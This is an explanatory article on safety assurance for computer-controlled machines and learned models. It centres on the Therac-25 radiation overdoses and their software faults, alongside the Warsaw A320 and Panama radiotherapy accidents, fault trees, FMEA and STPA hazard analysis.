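# Safety Assurance for AI-Controlled Physical Systems: Lessons from the Therac-25 and Other Early Software Accidents

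## Computer-controlled machines, learned models and safety assurance

Computers now control many machines that can injure people, including cars that brake by themselves, aircraft, factory robots, and machines that treat cancer with radiation. Safety assurance means establishing justified confidence that such a machine is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers developed most of its methods for software that people wrote line by line, and learned some of its hardest lessons from accidents. The best-known accidents involved the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six patients between 1985 and 1987. Parts of today's control software are instead models trained on data, and it is still unsettled how far the older methods apply to them.

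### The control loop

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which computers sense and control a physical process. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) gives surgical robots, self-driving cars and the smart grid as examples. NIST, the US standards institute, adds in its glossary entry *cyber physical systems* that the computational and physical parts together define how such a system behaves. So a braking system's program can only be judged together with the brakes, tyres and road.

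*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) uses automatic emergency braking as an example. Sensors such as a camera and a radar measure the road ahead. The controller, a computer, uses their readings to build a model of where the other cars and cyclists are, how much space they take up, and how fast and in which direction they are moving. It then computes whether a collision is coming and, if so, sends a command that overrides the driver. The actuators, here the brakes, slow the car. A fraction of a second later the sensors measure the road again, and the new readings reflect the effect of the braking, which closes the loop. Delay matters at every stage. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second, so if a correct command arrives half a second late, the car travels about 7 metres further before it brakes.

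Any part of the control loop can go wrong. A manhole cover can return a spurious radar echo, and braking hard in response may itself cause a crash. The feedback a controller receives matters as much as the commands it sends. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to one method of hazard analysis, describes a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking. Pilots pressed them longer and harder than in the real aircraft because the simulator left out the small dip of the nose that lets a pilot feel that the aircraft has stopped. Stronger pedals would have been the wrong repair because the problem was the missing feedback.

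### Hazards, interlocks and acceptable risk

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions in its surroundings. For the braking car, one hazard is that the car does not keep a safe distance from what is in front of it. A brake failure is one possible cause of that hazard. Leveson and Thomas warn against confusing the two, because an analyst who starts from "brake failure" will look for broken parts and may never ask what happens when every part works. The surrounding conditions are not part of the hazard because the system's engineers cannot control them. For example, radioactive material from a nuclear plant harms people only if the wind carries it toward them. The plant's engineers can control the release but not the wind, so the release is the hazard.

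An interlock is a device or check that prevents a dangerous action unless a required condition holds. Microwave ovens are a common example. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) page *Microwave Ovens*, every oven must have two independent interlocks that stop the microwaves the moment someone releases the latch or opens the door. The federal regulation, published in the eCFR, also requires a monitor that makes the oven inoperable if a required interlock fails, until someone repairs it. These protections keep the oven from producing microwaves with the door open, whatever buttons the cook presses.

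No set of interlocks eliminates danger, so engineers need a standard for "acceptably safe". The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as a function of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and considers a system safe if its risk is below what society tolerates in that setting. The tolerable level changes over time. For example, the Wright brothers accepted far more risk than airline passengers do now. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who took one flight a day would fly for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

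A low risk estimate is of little use if nobody has grounds to believe it. Varshney and Alemzadeh therefore distinguish risk, where the probabilities of the outcomes are known, from epistemic uncertainty, where they are not, and hold that safety means reducing both. This is why the definition of assurance includes the words "justified confidence". Assurance produces hazard analyses, test records, proofs and operating data, which a developer may assemble into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

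### Reliable and unsafe

A part is reliable if it consistently does what its specification requires, while safety depends on whether the whole machine, in its surroundings, causes unacceptable harm. People often treat reliability and safety as the same thing, and for a long time this caused few problems. *The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017) explains that engineers could test an electromechanical machine almost exhaustively and remove its design errors before anyone used it. That left mostly random wear to cause accidents, and reliability is quite a good measure of wear. Software does not wear out, and when it contributes to an accident, it has usually behaved exactly as designed.

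The accident involving an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in September 1993 shows how a reliable part can contribute to deaths. Such an aircraft slows down using wheel brakes, thrust reversers on the engines, and ground spoilers, which are wing panels that reduce lift and put weight on the wheels. Reversers and spoilers are dangerous in the air, so an interlock blocks them until the aircraft is on the ground. According to the official report, as transcribed by the University of Bielefeld (1996), the reversers deployed only if the shock absorbers of both main landing gears were compressed. The spoilers needed either that or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both gears.

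The aircraft came in fast, with a tailwind, in heavy rain, and touched down on its right gear alone, 770 metres past the start of the runway. The left gear touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. In between, the aircraft was on the ground in the ordinary sense, but it did not meet the specification's conditions, so neither the spoilers nor the reversers deployed. The wheel brakes did not take effect until about four seconds after the left gear touched down. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died.

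The interlock worked as specified, so a more reliable shock-absorber sensor would have held back the reversers for the same nine seconds. The official probable cause, reproduced by the accident archive BAAA, was the crew's decisions and actions, and the crew did land fast and long. That finding is compatible with a flaw in the interlock's specification, whose definition of "on the ground" did not cover a landing on one wheel in a crosswind.

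Leveson and Thomas collect similar cases. In their account of the Mars Polar Lander, the landing legs produced a brief false touchdown signal as they unfolded. The signal was expected but had been left out of the software requirements, and the software shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. Leveson attributes nearly all accidents involving software to flawed requirements and only a few to coding errors. She is an experienced investigator but gives no count to support this judgement, though the Warsaw and Mars accidents are both consistent with it.

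### Learned components

A learned component is a part of the control software whose behaviour was learned from data rather than written as rules by a programmer. It is usually a neural network, a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A training program feeds it examples, measures the error of each output with a loss function, and changes the numbers in small steps to reduce the error.

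Such a component can sit at several points in the loop. Most often it handles perception, turning camera or radar readings into a list of objects. In surgical robots, the National Academies report, learned models identify organs and track the surgeon's instruments. It can also handle planning, the choice of what to do next. Rueß and Burton note that conventional software still usually does this job, but that reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward, can also produce a planner. Or a single model can turn camera images directly into motor commands, as in an experimental self-driving car from the chip maker Nvidia. This arrangement has no intermediate list of objects that an engineer could check. The newest version is the vision-language-action model, which turns images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems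 with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) lists these among the large general-purpose models that developers are now building into vehicles, drones and robots.

Learned components differ from programmed control in three ways that matter for assurance. First, their requirements are implicit in data. A reviewer who knows about crosswind landings can read the requirement "both shock absorbers compressed" and object to it before anyone flies. A pedestrian detector has no such written requirement. Its developers gather pictures, people label them, and the labelled pictures stand in for a definition of "pedestrian". If none of the pictures shows a person in a wheelchair, the definition leaves out wheelchair users, and no document records the omission. The National Academies add that developers often train on data collected for another purpose, so even the range of conditions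 the model is meant for goes unstated. This may be the most awkward of the three differences, because if Leveson is right that software accidents come mainly from bad requirements, training moves the most likely source of error into the data, where reviewers have no written requirement to check.

The second change is that engineers have to measure the behaviour, because they cannot read it off the code. The code of a neural network is short and says almost nothing about what the network will do; that depends on the trained numbers, which no one knows how to read in full. What training minimises is the average loss over m examples,

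R_emp(h) = (1/m) · Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where h is the model, xᵢ an input, yᵢ the right answer and L the loss. What matters in use is the expected loss R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)] over the inputs the machine will actually meet, and the measured average is only an estimate of it. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that even a good estimate can mislead, since L is normally an abstract distance between output and answer and has nothing to do with injury. Unless someone builds the difference in, overlooking a litter bin and overlooking a child cost the same.

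The measured error rates are also high by the standards of safety engineering. The National Academies compare an error rate of 5 percent, which is excellent on the ImageNet benchmark of labelled photographs, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that engineers expect of the most critical subsystems. The comparison is rough, because one figure counts wrong labels per photograph and the other counts failures in operation, and a car takes many pictures of the same pedestrian. The best ImageNet models have also since gone below 3 percent. Even so, the gap is still about seven orders of magnitude, and the National Academies consider it essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone. Even a model that closed it could be a reliable part of an unsafe system. Zheng and colleagues argue that a strong benchmark score does not establish that the whole system behaves correctly, because information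 can get lost or distorted at each step from sensor to model to plan to movement.

Finally, a learned component can fail on inputs unlike its training data, a problem called distribution shift. The National Academies cite a racing drone, trained by reinforcement learning, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After the organisers changed the track slightly, the human pilots won easily. Programmed software also fails on unforeseen inputs, as the A320's interlock did, so the difference is one of degree. But engineers can find where a programmed condition stops holding. For a camera image with a million pixels, it is hard even to define which inputs the training data cover, since every image is far from every other. A model's confidence is also a poor warning of these failures. A classifier's confidence usually reflects how far an input lies from the boundary between two classes, and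 Varshney and Alemzadeh call that distance fairly meaningless in regions with few or no training examples, so a classifier can be confident and wrong there.

### The Therac-25 as the reference case

The Therac-25 contained no learned component, but it is still the first example engineers cite. One reason is that Leveson and Turner (1993) published an unusually thorough account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, and few later software accidents have received one like it. Another is that the machine had many separate weaknesses, most of them in how people analysed, built, used and repaired it. Training a model from data does not fix such weaknesses. Leveson reviewed the causes thirty years later and found most of them still common across industries. In *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), a medical physicist drew new lessons from the machine. The essay *What will be AI's Challenger disaster*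 (2025) treats it as the precedent for harm from AI in medical devices, and *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) tries out a new method of analysis on a model of it. The case is unusual in one respect, because coding errors played a part in it, which Leveson and Turner noted is rare. The other causes are common: a hazard analysis with gaps, safety devices replaced by software, code reused from an earlier machine, failure probabilities with no basis, tests that missed rare faults, reliance on operators to catch the machine's errors, repairs that were too narrow, and poor reporting of incidents.

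## The Therac-25 overdoses and the two software faults behind them

The Therac-25 was a medical linear accelerator, a machine that speeds up electrons and aims them at a tumour. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, designed it in the 1970s and had a commercial version ready in late 1982. Eleven went into use, five in the United States and six in Canada. Investigators later traced three of the six known overdoses to two separate software faults, but never established the cause of the other three.

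### One beam, two treatments

The Therac-25 gave two kinds of treatment with the same electron beam, so a hospital could buy one machine instead of two. In electron mode, the beam entered the patient directly, which suits shallow tumours. In X-ray mode, the beam struck a target that converted it into X-rays, which reach deeper tissue. Electron treatments used energies from 5 to 25 million electron volts (MeV), and X-ray treatments always used 25 MeV.

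The raw beam was narrow and concentrated enough to destroy healthy tissue, so each mode needed its own equipment between the beam and the patient. In electron mode, scanning magnets spread the beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, the X-rays from the target passed through a cone-shaped flattening filter, which made the dose even across the area. The filter absorbed so much radiation that the machine needed a beam current about 100 times higher than in electron mode to deliver a useful dose.

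All this equipment sat on a turntable, which rotated the right set into the beam's path:

| Turntable position | Equipment in the beam's path | Beam current |
|---|---|---|
| Electron | Scanning magnets and an ion chamber | Low |
| X-ray | Target, flattening filter and an ion chamber | About 100 times higher |
| Field light | Mirror | None intended |

The ion chambers measured the dose. In the field-light position, which was used for aiming, the mirror sent ordinary light along the beam's path to show the operator where the beam would land on the patient. This position had no ion chamber because the designers expected no beam there.

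*Medical Devices* (Leveson, 1995) describes the basic hazard of every machine of this type, which is that a turntable in the wrong position leaves no filter to weaken the high-current beam. If the Therac-25 fired this beam with the turntable in the electron position, the beam reached the patient as a thin stream of electrons. The stream was so dense that it saturated the ion chamber, exceeding what the chamber could measure. The chamber's reading then came out far too low, so the machine could deliver a huge overdose and report an underdose.

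The computer moved the turntable and checked its position using a three-bit code from three small switches. Earlier machines had used electromechanical interlocks to confirm the position, and AECL replaced many of these with software checks.

### The six overdoses

A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, equal to a hundredth of a gray, the unit now in general use. A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads to a small part of the body. About 500 rads to the whole body kills half of the people who receive it. The patients overdosed by the Therac-25 received far more than that, but over small areas, so the harm depended largely on which tissue the beam hit.

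| Place and date | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kennestone centre, Marietta, Georgia, 3 June 1985 | 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm and shoulder; died in a road accident in 1990 |
| Hamilton, Ontario, 26 July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip injury; died of cancer in November 1985 |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | No figure, but much less than at Yakima in 1987 | Skin ulcer and dead tissue, which surgeons repaired; alive in 1993 |
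| Tyler, Texas, 21 March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died of the overdose after five months |
| Tyler, Texas, 11 April 1986 | Over 4,000, perhaps 25,000 | Brain injury; died of the overdose after three weeks |
| Yakima, Washington, 17 January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April 1987 of complications of the overdose, already terminally ill with cancer |

The overdoses clearly caused the two deaths at Tyler. They contributed to the 1987 death at Yakima, though the patient already had terminal cancer and his family's lawsuits alleged only that the overdose made him die sooner and suffer more. The autopsy of the Hamilton patient found that she died of her cancer, but that the radiation injury would have required a total hip replacement had she lived. The Kennestone patient's death was unrelated to radiation. *Fatal Dose* (Rose, 1994), a magazine investigation, reports that a truck hit her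 car.

At Kennestone, a 61-year-old woman was receiving electron treatment near her collarbone after surgery to remove a breast tumour. She felt intense heat and told the technician that the machine had burned her. The technician replied that this was impossible, and there was no mark on her skin. About two weeks later the hospital's physicist, Tim Still, noticed a red patch on her back that matched the one on her chest, as though a burn had gone through her. Still estimated from the injury that the dose was at least 8,000 rads.

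The Hamilton patient, a 40-year-old woman, was having her 24th treatment. The machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose", so the operator pressed the key to proceed. The same thing happened on the next four attempts. The patient described a burning, tingling shock in her hip, and three days later the hip was painful and badly swollen.

The injury at Yakima in December 1985 was milder and harder to recognise. A woman's right hip turned red in parallel stripes. The stripes could have come from the slots in the blocking trays, which sat in the beam's path, but somebody had thrown the trays away before the staff decided the reaction was abnormal. They considered her chemotherapy as a cause, but it would have affected other treated areas too and would not have left stripes. They also X-rayed the heating pad she slept with, but its wires did not match the stripes. The hospital recorded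 the cause as unknown. The staff did not re-examine the case until after the 1987 overdose, when they concluded that the machine had injured her.

At Tyler, a man came in for his ninth 180-rad treatment to his upper back. The operator typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, returned to the bottom of the screen and turned on the beam. The machine stopped almost at once and displayed a delivered dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. She pressed the key to proceed. The patient had felt something like hot coffee on his back and was getting up from the table when the second exposure hit him. Three weeks later, the same operator made the same correction before treating another man for skin cancer on his face. He saw a flash of light, heard a sizzling sound and felt as if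 the side of his face were on fire. An autopsy found radiation injury to the right temporal lobe of his brain and to the brain stem.

A rough calculation shows how a beam lasting a fraction of a second could deliver such a large dose. The prescribed field on the first Tyler patient's back measured 10 by 17 cm. Concentrating the same beam on about one square centimetre multiplies the dose rate there by about 170. The higher current used for X-rays multiplies it by another 100, for a combined factor of about 17,000. If a normal treatment delivers 180 rads in a minute, or 3 rads a second, the concentrated beam delivers about 51,000 rads a second. The machine took 0.3 seconds to shut the beam off, which would have delivered roughly 15,000 rads. Simulations after the accident gave 16,500 to 25,000 rads.

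None of the dose figures is exact. Leveson and Turner report that doses varied enormously when several clinics reproduced the faults. The beam came in pulses, and the software set very different starting pulse rates on different machines, so the number of pulses that got through before the shut-off also differed. The doses were also hard to measure. The Tyler physicist first recorded about 804 rads, realised that the ion chamber had saturated, extended its range and concluded that the dose was above 4,000 rads. AECL then measured 25,000 rads at the centre of the field on its own machine.

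### The evidence about the software

No official accident investigation took place. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, sworn testimony, correspondence, and the records of the American and Canadian regulators. They sought more than one source for important facts and warned that the documents might be wrong. They could learn little about AECL's internal work. One person had written the software over several years in assembly language, a notation close to the computer's own instructions. The programmer left the company in 1986, and none of the AECL employees who testified in one lawsuit could describe his training or experience. AECL kept the software design secret, so what outsiders know about the Tyler fault comes mainly from a description the company wrote for the FDA. Leveson and Turner tried to clarify this description but acknowledged that it leaves some questions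 unanswered.

Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, began the investigation of the Tyler fault. After the second accident there, he took the machine out of service and sat at the console with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. According to Rose, they spent hours that Friday evening entering and correcting the prescription. They eventually found that the machine malfunctioned only if the operator made the correction quickly. Hager had to practise before he could reproduce the malfunction at will. The next day an AECL engineer reported that he could not reproduce it, and succeeded only after Hager told him to type faster.

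### The Tyler fault

The Therac-25's computer ran several tasks side by side. A scheduler started them every tenth of a second, the critical ones first. The tasks communicated and coordinated only through shared variables, places in memory that more than one task could read or change. After one task checked a variable, another could change it before the first acted on the value. This could cause race conditions, errors in which the result depends on the order in which tasks run.

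The Tyler overdoses involved three of the program's tasks. The keyboard task read what the operator typed and stored the chosen mode and energy in a shared two-byte variable. The turntable task read the low byte and moved the turntable to match. The data-entry routine, part of the task that managed the treatment, used the high byte to look up the beam settings. As far as Leveson and Turner could tell, nothing in the program checked that the turntable and the beam settings agreed.

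After choosing the beam settings, the data-entry routine set the bending magnets, which took about eight seconds because there were several of them and each needed a delay. The programmer had foreseen that an operator might edit the prescription during this time. The delay routine therefore looked for edits, but only while a certain flag was on, and it turned the flag off at the end of the first delay. In simplified form:

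```
KEYBOARD TASK
    whenever the operator types a mode or energy:
        write it into both bytes of the shared variable
    when the cursor reaches the bottom line:
        entry_complete = yes

TURNTABLE TASK
    turn the turntable to suit the low byte

DATA-ENTRY ROUTINE
    choose the beam settings to suit the high byte
    look_for_edits = yes
    for each bending magnet:            # about 8 seconds in total
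        adjust the magnet and wait
        if look_for_edits and mode or energy has changed:
            leave, and choose the settings again
        look_for_edits = no             # the fault: off after one magnet
    if entry_complete:
        go on to the set-up test
```

With this fault in the program, the operator's correction at Tyler led to an overdose as follows:

1. She typed "x". The keyboard task stored X-ray mode in the shared variable, and the data-entry routine chose the high beam current and began setting the magnets.
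2. She pressed the return key until the cursor reached the bottom line, and the keyboard task marked the entry as complete.
3. She saw the mistake, moved the cursor up, typed "e" and returned to the bottom line, all before the eight seconds were over. The shared variable now held electron mode.
4. The turntable task read the new value and put the turntable in the electron position.
5. The magnet routine finished. It had stopped looking for edits after the first delay, so the data-entry routine never learned of the change. It found the entry marked as complete and moved on, leaving the X-ray settings in force.

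The screen showed electron mode and a message that the beam was ready. When the operator turned the beam on, it passed through the electron position at the X-ray current, and nothing weakened it or spread it out.

Experience made the accident more likely because an operator who had entered hundreds of prescriptions could finish editing within the eight seconds, while a slow typist could not.

The variable that marked the entry as complete had a related weakness. It recorded that the cursor had reached the bottom line, but not whether it was still there. The program could therefore leave data entry while the operator was still making changes, and AECL added another variable to prevent this. The published description does not make clear why slow corrections had usually been harmless despite this weakness. Computer scientist Michael Walfish's teaching handout, *Handout for CS 439* (2013), gives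 a reconstruction of the Tyler fault, labeled a "best guess", in which the program ignores everything else for eight seconds. Leveson and Turner's account is the better guide because it follows AECL's description closely. In their account, the program had a check for edits that worked briefly and then switched itself off.

### The Yakima fault

The patient at Yakima in January 1987 was to receive a total of 86 rads. Two exposures of 4 and 3 rads would produce films to verify his position, and an X-ray treatment of 79 rads would follow. After the films, the operator went into the treatment room and used a hand control to turn the turntable to the field-light position to check the alignment. He then gave the "set" command, which should have returned the turntable to the treatment position. Accounts differ on whether he pressed the button on the hand control or typed the command at the console.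 The operator also forgot to remove the film from under the patient.

The console showed that the beam was ready, and the operator turned it on. The machine displayed no dose and paused after five or six seconds. He pressed the key to proceed, and it paused again. The patient reported a burning feeling in his chest.

The hospital's physicist exposed another film in the beam, using X-ray settings with the turntable in the field-light position. The result appeared to match the forgotten film from the accident. AECL spent a week checking the hardware, concluded that hardware alone was probably not to blame, and then found a software fault that could explain the accident. From early measurements, AECL estimated the dose at 4,000 to 5,000 rads per exposure, or 8,000 to 10,000 for the two.

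The fault was in a later stage of the program than the one at Tyler. After the operator entered the prescription, a routine called Set-Up Test ran repeatedly, often several hundred times, while it waited for the machine to be ready. It used a nonzero value in a shared variable, Class3, to indicate that the turntable still needed checking. Another task, the housekeeper, read Class3. If the value was not zero, the housekeeper checked the turntable and, if the position was wrong, recorded a fault that blocked the treatment. If the value was zero, it skipped the check.

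Set-Up Test only needed to set Class3 to a fixed nonzero number, but the programmer had it add one to Class3 on every pass. Class3 was a single byte, whose eight binary digits can hold values only from 0 to 255, so adding one to 255 returned it to zero. This happened on every 256th pass, and the housekeeper then did not check the turntable.

In the accident, the operator gave the "set" command just as Class3 returned to zero. The program found no recorded fault and allowed treatment to proceed with the turntable still in the field-light position. The machine then produced its full 25 MeV beam with no target, filter or scanning. The beam hit the steel mirror, which scattered and deflected it towards the patient. The field-light position had no ion chamber, which would explain why the console displayed no dose.

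If Set-Up Test ran once per scheduler cycle, or ten times a second, Class3 returned to zero about every 26 seconds. Most of these returns to zero were harmless, because an accident also required the turntable to be out of position and the operator to give the command at that moment.

Leveson and Turner call the Yakima fault a type of race condition, but Walfish disagrees in his handout. He rewrote the logic as a single task and the error remained, because a one-byte counter overflows regardless of the number of tasks. He is right about the fault's origin, but timing still determined whether it hurt anyone, as it did with the Tyler fault, which is why it stayed hidden for so long. The distinction matters to programmers looking for similar errors because better coordination between tasks would have helped at Tyler but would not have stopped the counter from overflowing at Yakima.

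### The unexplained accidents

Leveson and Turner say that nobody can determine which particular software errors, if any, caused the 1985 accidents at Kennestone, Hamilton and Yakima. Rose less cautiously blames the Class3 counter for Hamilton and both Yakima accidents.

The evidence that the counter was the cause is strongest for Hamilton. Ed Miller, an FDA official, said in a January 1987 conference call that the same situation had probably occurred there. In both accidents the console displayed no dose, as expected with the turntable in the field-light position. AECL had blamed a faulty position switch at Hamilton, but its engineers could never make the switch fail in that way. Leveson and Turner also think software was the probable cause. However, the resemblance between the two accidents is weaker evidence than reproducing the fault would be, and nobody had a film from Hamilton to compare.

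The main evidence about the first Yakima accident is that both patients there had striped burns, which suggests the radiation reached them through the slotted trays. The burns do not show which fault released the beam, because an overdose from another error could have passed through the same slots.

The accident at Kennestone looks more like those at Tyler. The patient was having electron treatment, and her burn was the size of a small coin. An AECL manager later testified that in February or March 1985 engineers had found a problem with the cursor-up key in the Kennestone machine's service mode and believed they had fixed it. Leveson and Turner could not tell whether this problem was related to the Tyler fault. The hospital had switched off the printing of treatment data, so no record survives of what the operator entered that day.

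### Why fixing the bugs was not enough

Leveson and Turner conclude from these accidents that fixing individual bugs is not the way to make a system safe. They argue that almost any complex program will behave unexpectedly under some conditions, so there is always another bug. They consider the general design of the Therac-25's software, and the decision to rely on that software for safety, more important than either coding error.

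AECL knew about the Tyler fault in April 1986, and nine months later a fault in a different part of the program caused the overdose of a patient at Yakima. By February 1987 the FDA had learned of at least two more software features that could expose a patient to radiation by mistake. One turned on the beam if the operator pressed certain editing keys at the wrong moment.

To rely on bug fixes alone, AECL would have needed good grounds for believing that it had fixed the last dangerous bug. It had none, and could not even say what had caused three of the accidents. This argument does not depend on a general rule about almost all complex software, which two faults in one badly designed program could not prove. A reviewer might have found every serious error in a much simpler program.

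Designers can protect against such faults without finding them first. At Tyler and Yakima, different software errors led to the same hazard, a high-current beam with the turntable in the wrong position. A device that detected this state and blocked the beam would have prevented the overdoses at both sites, whatever the software did. The older Therac-20 also contained the Tyler fault, but its independent circuits kept the beam off, so the fault only blew fuses and tripped breakers.

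## Hazard analysis that leaves out the software or the learned model

In March 1983, more than two years before the first known overdose, AECL analysed the safety of the Therac-25 with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a harmful event back to its possible causes. Nearly all the responsibility for the patient's safety lay with the software, yet Leveson and Turner found that the analysts had apparently left it out. AECL's report made three assumptions:

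1. Extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and the analysis did not include any that remained.
2. Software does not degrade through wear, fatigue or copying.
3. Computers make errors because hardware components are faulty, or because radiation or electromagnetic noise disturbs them at random.

The second assumption is true. The third is reasonable for the computer's electronics but does not cover its program. The tree contained a box labelled "Computer selects wrong energy" and another for the wrong mode, each with a tiny probability that the report did not justify. Something very close to this happened at Tyler. But under the three assumptions the boxes covered only electronic failures, so the analysts had included roughly the right event but excluded the cause that later produced it.

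### How fault trees and failure mode analysis work

A fault tree starts with the harmful event at the top. The analyst asks what could directly bring it about and joins the answers with a gate. An OR gate means that any one of the causes is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must be present. The analyst then does the same for each cause, and stops at basic events, which are usually failures with a known rate, such as a resistor that stops conducting. A much simplified tree for the Therac-25's main hazard could look like this:

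```
High-current beam reaches the patient with nothing to weaken it
  AND
  ├── beam current is at the X-ray setting
  └── turntable is not in the X-ray position
        OR
        ├── turntable motor or lock fails
        ├── position switch gives a false reading
        └── computer selects the wrong position
```

If two causes in a fault tree are independent and have probabilities p and q, an AND gate gives p × q and an OR gate gives 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), which is close to p + q when both are small. Independence is a strong assumption, and it did not hold at Tyler, where a single correction by the operator produced the mismatch between beam current and turntable position.

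Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. The analyst lists the components, asks how each could fail, and traces the effects of each failure upwards. For example, a position switch might stick open, so that the computer cannot detect the turntable's position. FMEA covers one failure at a time, so engineers often add a fault tree to find dangerous combinations.

AECL used both methods in a second analysis, finished in 1988 after the accidents, and this time included the software. The analysts treated any combination of software faults as a single event and did not count on the software to limit the damage from its own errors, an approach that Leveson and Turner call reasonable and conservative. The analysis led to ten hardware changes, including interlocks to back up the software's control of beam energy and electron scanning. So both methods can include software.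 An analyst can treat "the software does the wrong thing" as a single event and design the machine to survive it, but this doesn't help the analyst work out which wrong things the software might do, or under what conditions.

### Accidents in which every part works

Both methods divide a system into parts, analyze each one, and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas state that this is valid only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together, form no feedback loops, and have interactions simple enough to examine in pairs. Electromechanical machines came close enough to meeting these conditions, but computer-controlled machines do not because they rely on feedback.

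In one of their examples, from the car ferries of Washington State, a rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. Every car parked on a moving ferry does this, so the device disabled the rental cars. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. An FMEA of the cars or the ferries would not have listed this problem, because no part had broken.

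Learned components can cause the same difficulty. An FMEA of a car's camera might list a missing image, a frozen image and a dirty lens. None of these covers a perception model that runs on time but classifies the side of a trailer as open sky. An analyst who assumes the model works because it did well on a test set repeats the first assumption of the 1983 analysis. *UniSTPA* (2025), a study of driving systems in which a learned model handles everything from sensor readings to driving, criticizes fault trees and FMEA for assuming that accidents begin with a component failure.

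Leveson argues that flawed requirements cause nearly all software accidents. If she is right, the usual remedies address the wrong problem. She says that engineers have many techniques for showing that software meets its requirements but few for identifying the requirements that safety depends on, and that nearly all standards for safety-critical software focus on showing that requirements are met. Even the Tyler fault, a coding error, was deadly only because nobody had designed the program to compare the turntable's position with the beam settings before firing.

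### The Panama overdoses

In 2000 and 2001, 28 patients at Panama's national cancer institute received about twice the intended dose of radiation at each treatment. The International Atomic Energy Agency sent a team of doctors and physicists at the government's request, and its report, *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001), traces the overdoses to the software used to plan the treatments.

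Radiotherapy staff place shielding blocks in the beam to protect healthy tissue. At the institute, a physicist traced the outline of each block on a tablet, and the planning software calculated how long the beam had to stay on. The software accepted at most four blocks for each beam direction, but one doctor wanted five. At first the physicists left the smallest block out of the calculation, which made the dose a few percent too low. In August 2000 they found that they could enter several blocks as one by tracing a loop along all the inner edges and then another along the outer edges. The calculated treatment time was essentially correct if the two loops ran in opposite directions, but about twice as long as it should have been if they ran in the same direction. The software gave no warning, and its diagram of the blocks looked the same as when a physicist entered them correctly.

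Several checks missed the error. A second physicist checked that the staff had copied the numbers correctly from the printout, but nobody recalculated a treatment time by hand. In November, doctors noticed unusually long-lasting diarrhoea in some patients and asked for a review of those patients' treatment plans. The physicists found nothing wrong because they assumed the computer's results were correct. In February 2001 outside auditors tested the software with one block and measured doses within 2.1 percent of the prescription, but nobody had told them about the new way of entering blocks. The physicists discovered the problem in March. By the time the IAEA team arrived in May, eight of the patients had died, at least five of them probably from radiation. The team expected about three quarters of the 20 survivors to develop serious complications.

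The IAEA confirmed that the radiotherapy equipment had worked properly and was adequately calibrated, so a search for broken parts would have found nothing. It is less clear whether the software contained a coding error. Consultants from an American cancer hospital found no full explanation, but suspected that the calculation ignored scattered radiation when outlines were entered in a certain form. The manual stated the four-block limit but did not explain how to trace the outlines. Whether or not there was a coding error, a requirement to reject any outline the software could not handle would have prevented the overdoses. The Panama accident therefore supports Leveson's argument, though the software may have departed from its specification.

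### The steps of STPA

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such causes before an accident. It is based on systems theory, which treats safety as an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how the parts of a system interact and no part has it alone. For example, each airline could choose the best time and route for its own flights and still contribute to a collision, so air traffic control imposes minimum distances between aircraft. In this view, an accident happens when nothing adequately enforces such a constraint. The controller that should have enforced it may be a program, a person or an organisation.

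The analysis has four steps:

1. **Losses and hazards.** The people with a stake in the system state which losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or damage. The analysts then list the hazards that could lead to those losses, usually no more than seven to ten, and turn each one around into a constraint.
2. **Control structure.** They draw the controllers, the commands each one gives, and the feedback it receives.
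3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, they ask in what context it would lead to a hazard. There are four possibilities: the controller does not give the command; it gives the command when it should not; it gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order; or it stops too soon or continues too long.
4. **Loss scenarios.** They work out why a controller might act in this way, and why the machine might not properly carry out a correct command.

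Leveson and Thomas state that the list of four kinds of unsafe control action is provably complete. Only the categories are complete, so analysts still have to think of the contexts in which a command would be unsafe. The context is essential because engineers would not build in a command that was always unsafe.

### "Beam on" in the Therac-25

For the Therac-25, the main loss is that radiation injures or kills a patient, and a second is that a tumour goes untreated. The corresponding hazards are that the patient receives too much or overly concentrated radiation, and that the patient receives too little.

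The operator sends commands to the computer through the keyboard. The computer sends commands to the turntable, the magnets and the beam, and receives feedback from the position switches and ion chambers. It displays part of this feedback on the operator's screen. A fuller diagram would add the hospital's physicists and AECL, who controlled the treatment less directly, through procedures and software changes.

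| Kind of unsafe control action | "Beam on" | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The computer does not start the beam when everything is correctly set up | Too little radiation |
| Given when unsafe | It starts the beam at the X-ray current with the turntable in the electron or field-light position | Too much, too concentrated |
| Too early, too late or out of order | It starts the beam before the machine has adopted the operator's latest corrections | Too much or too little |
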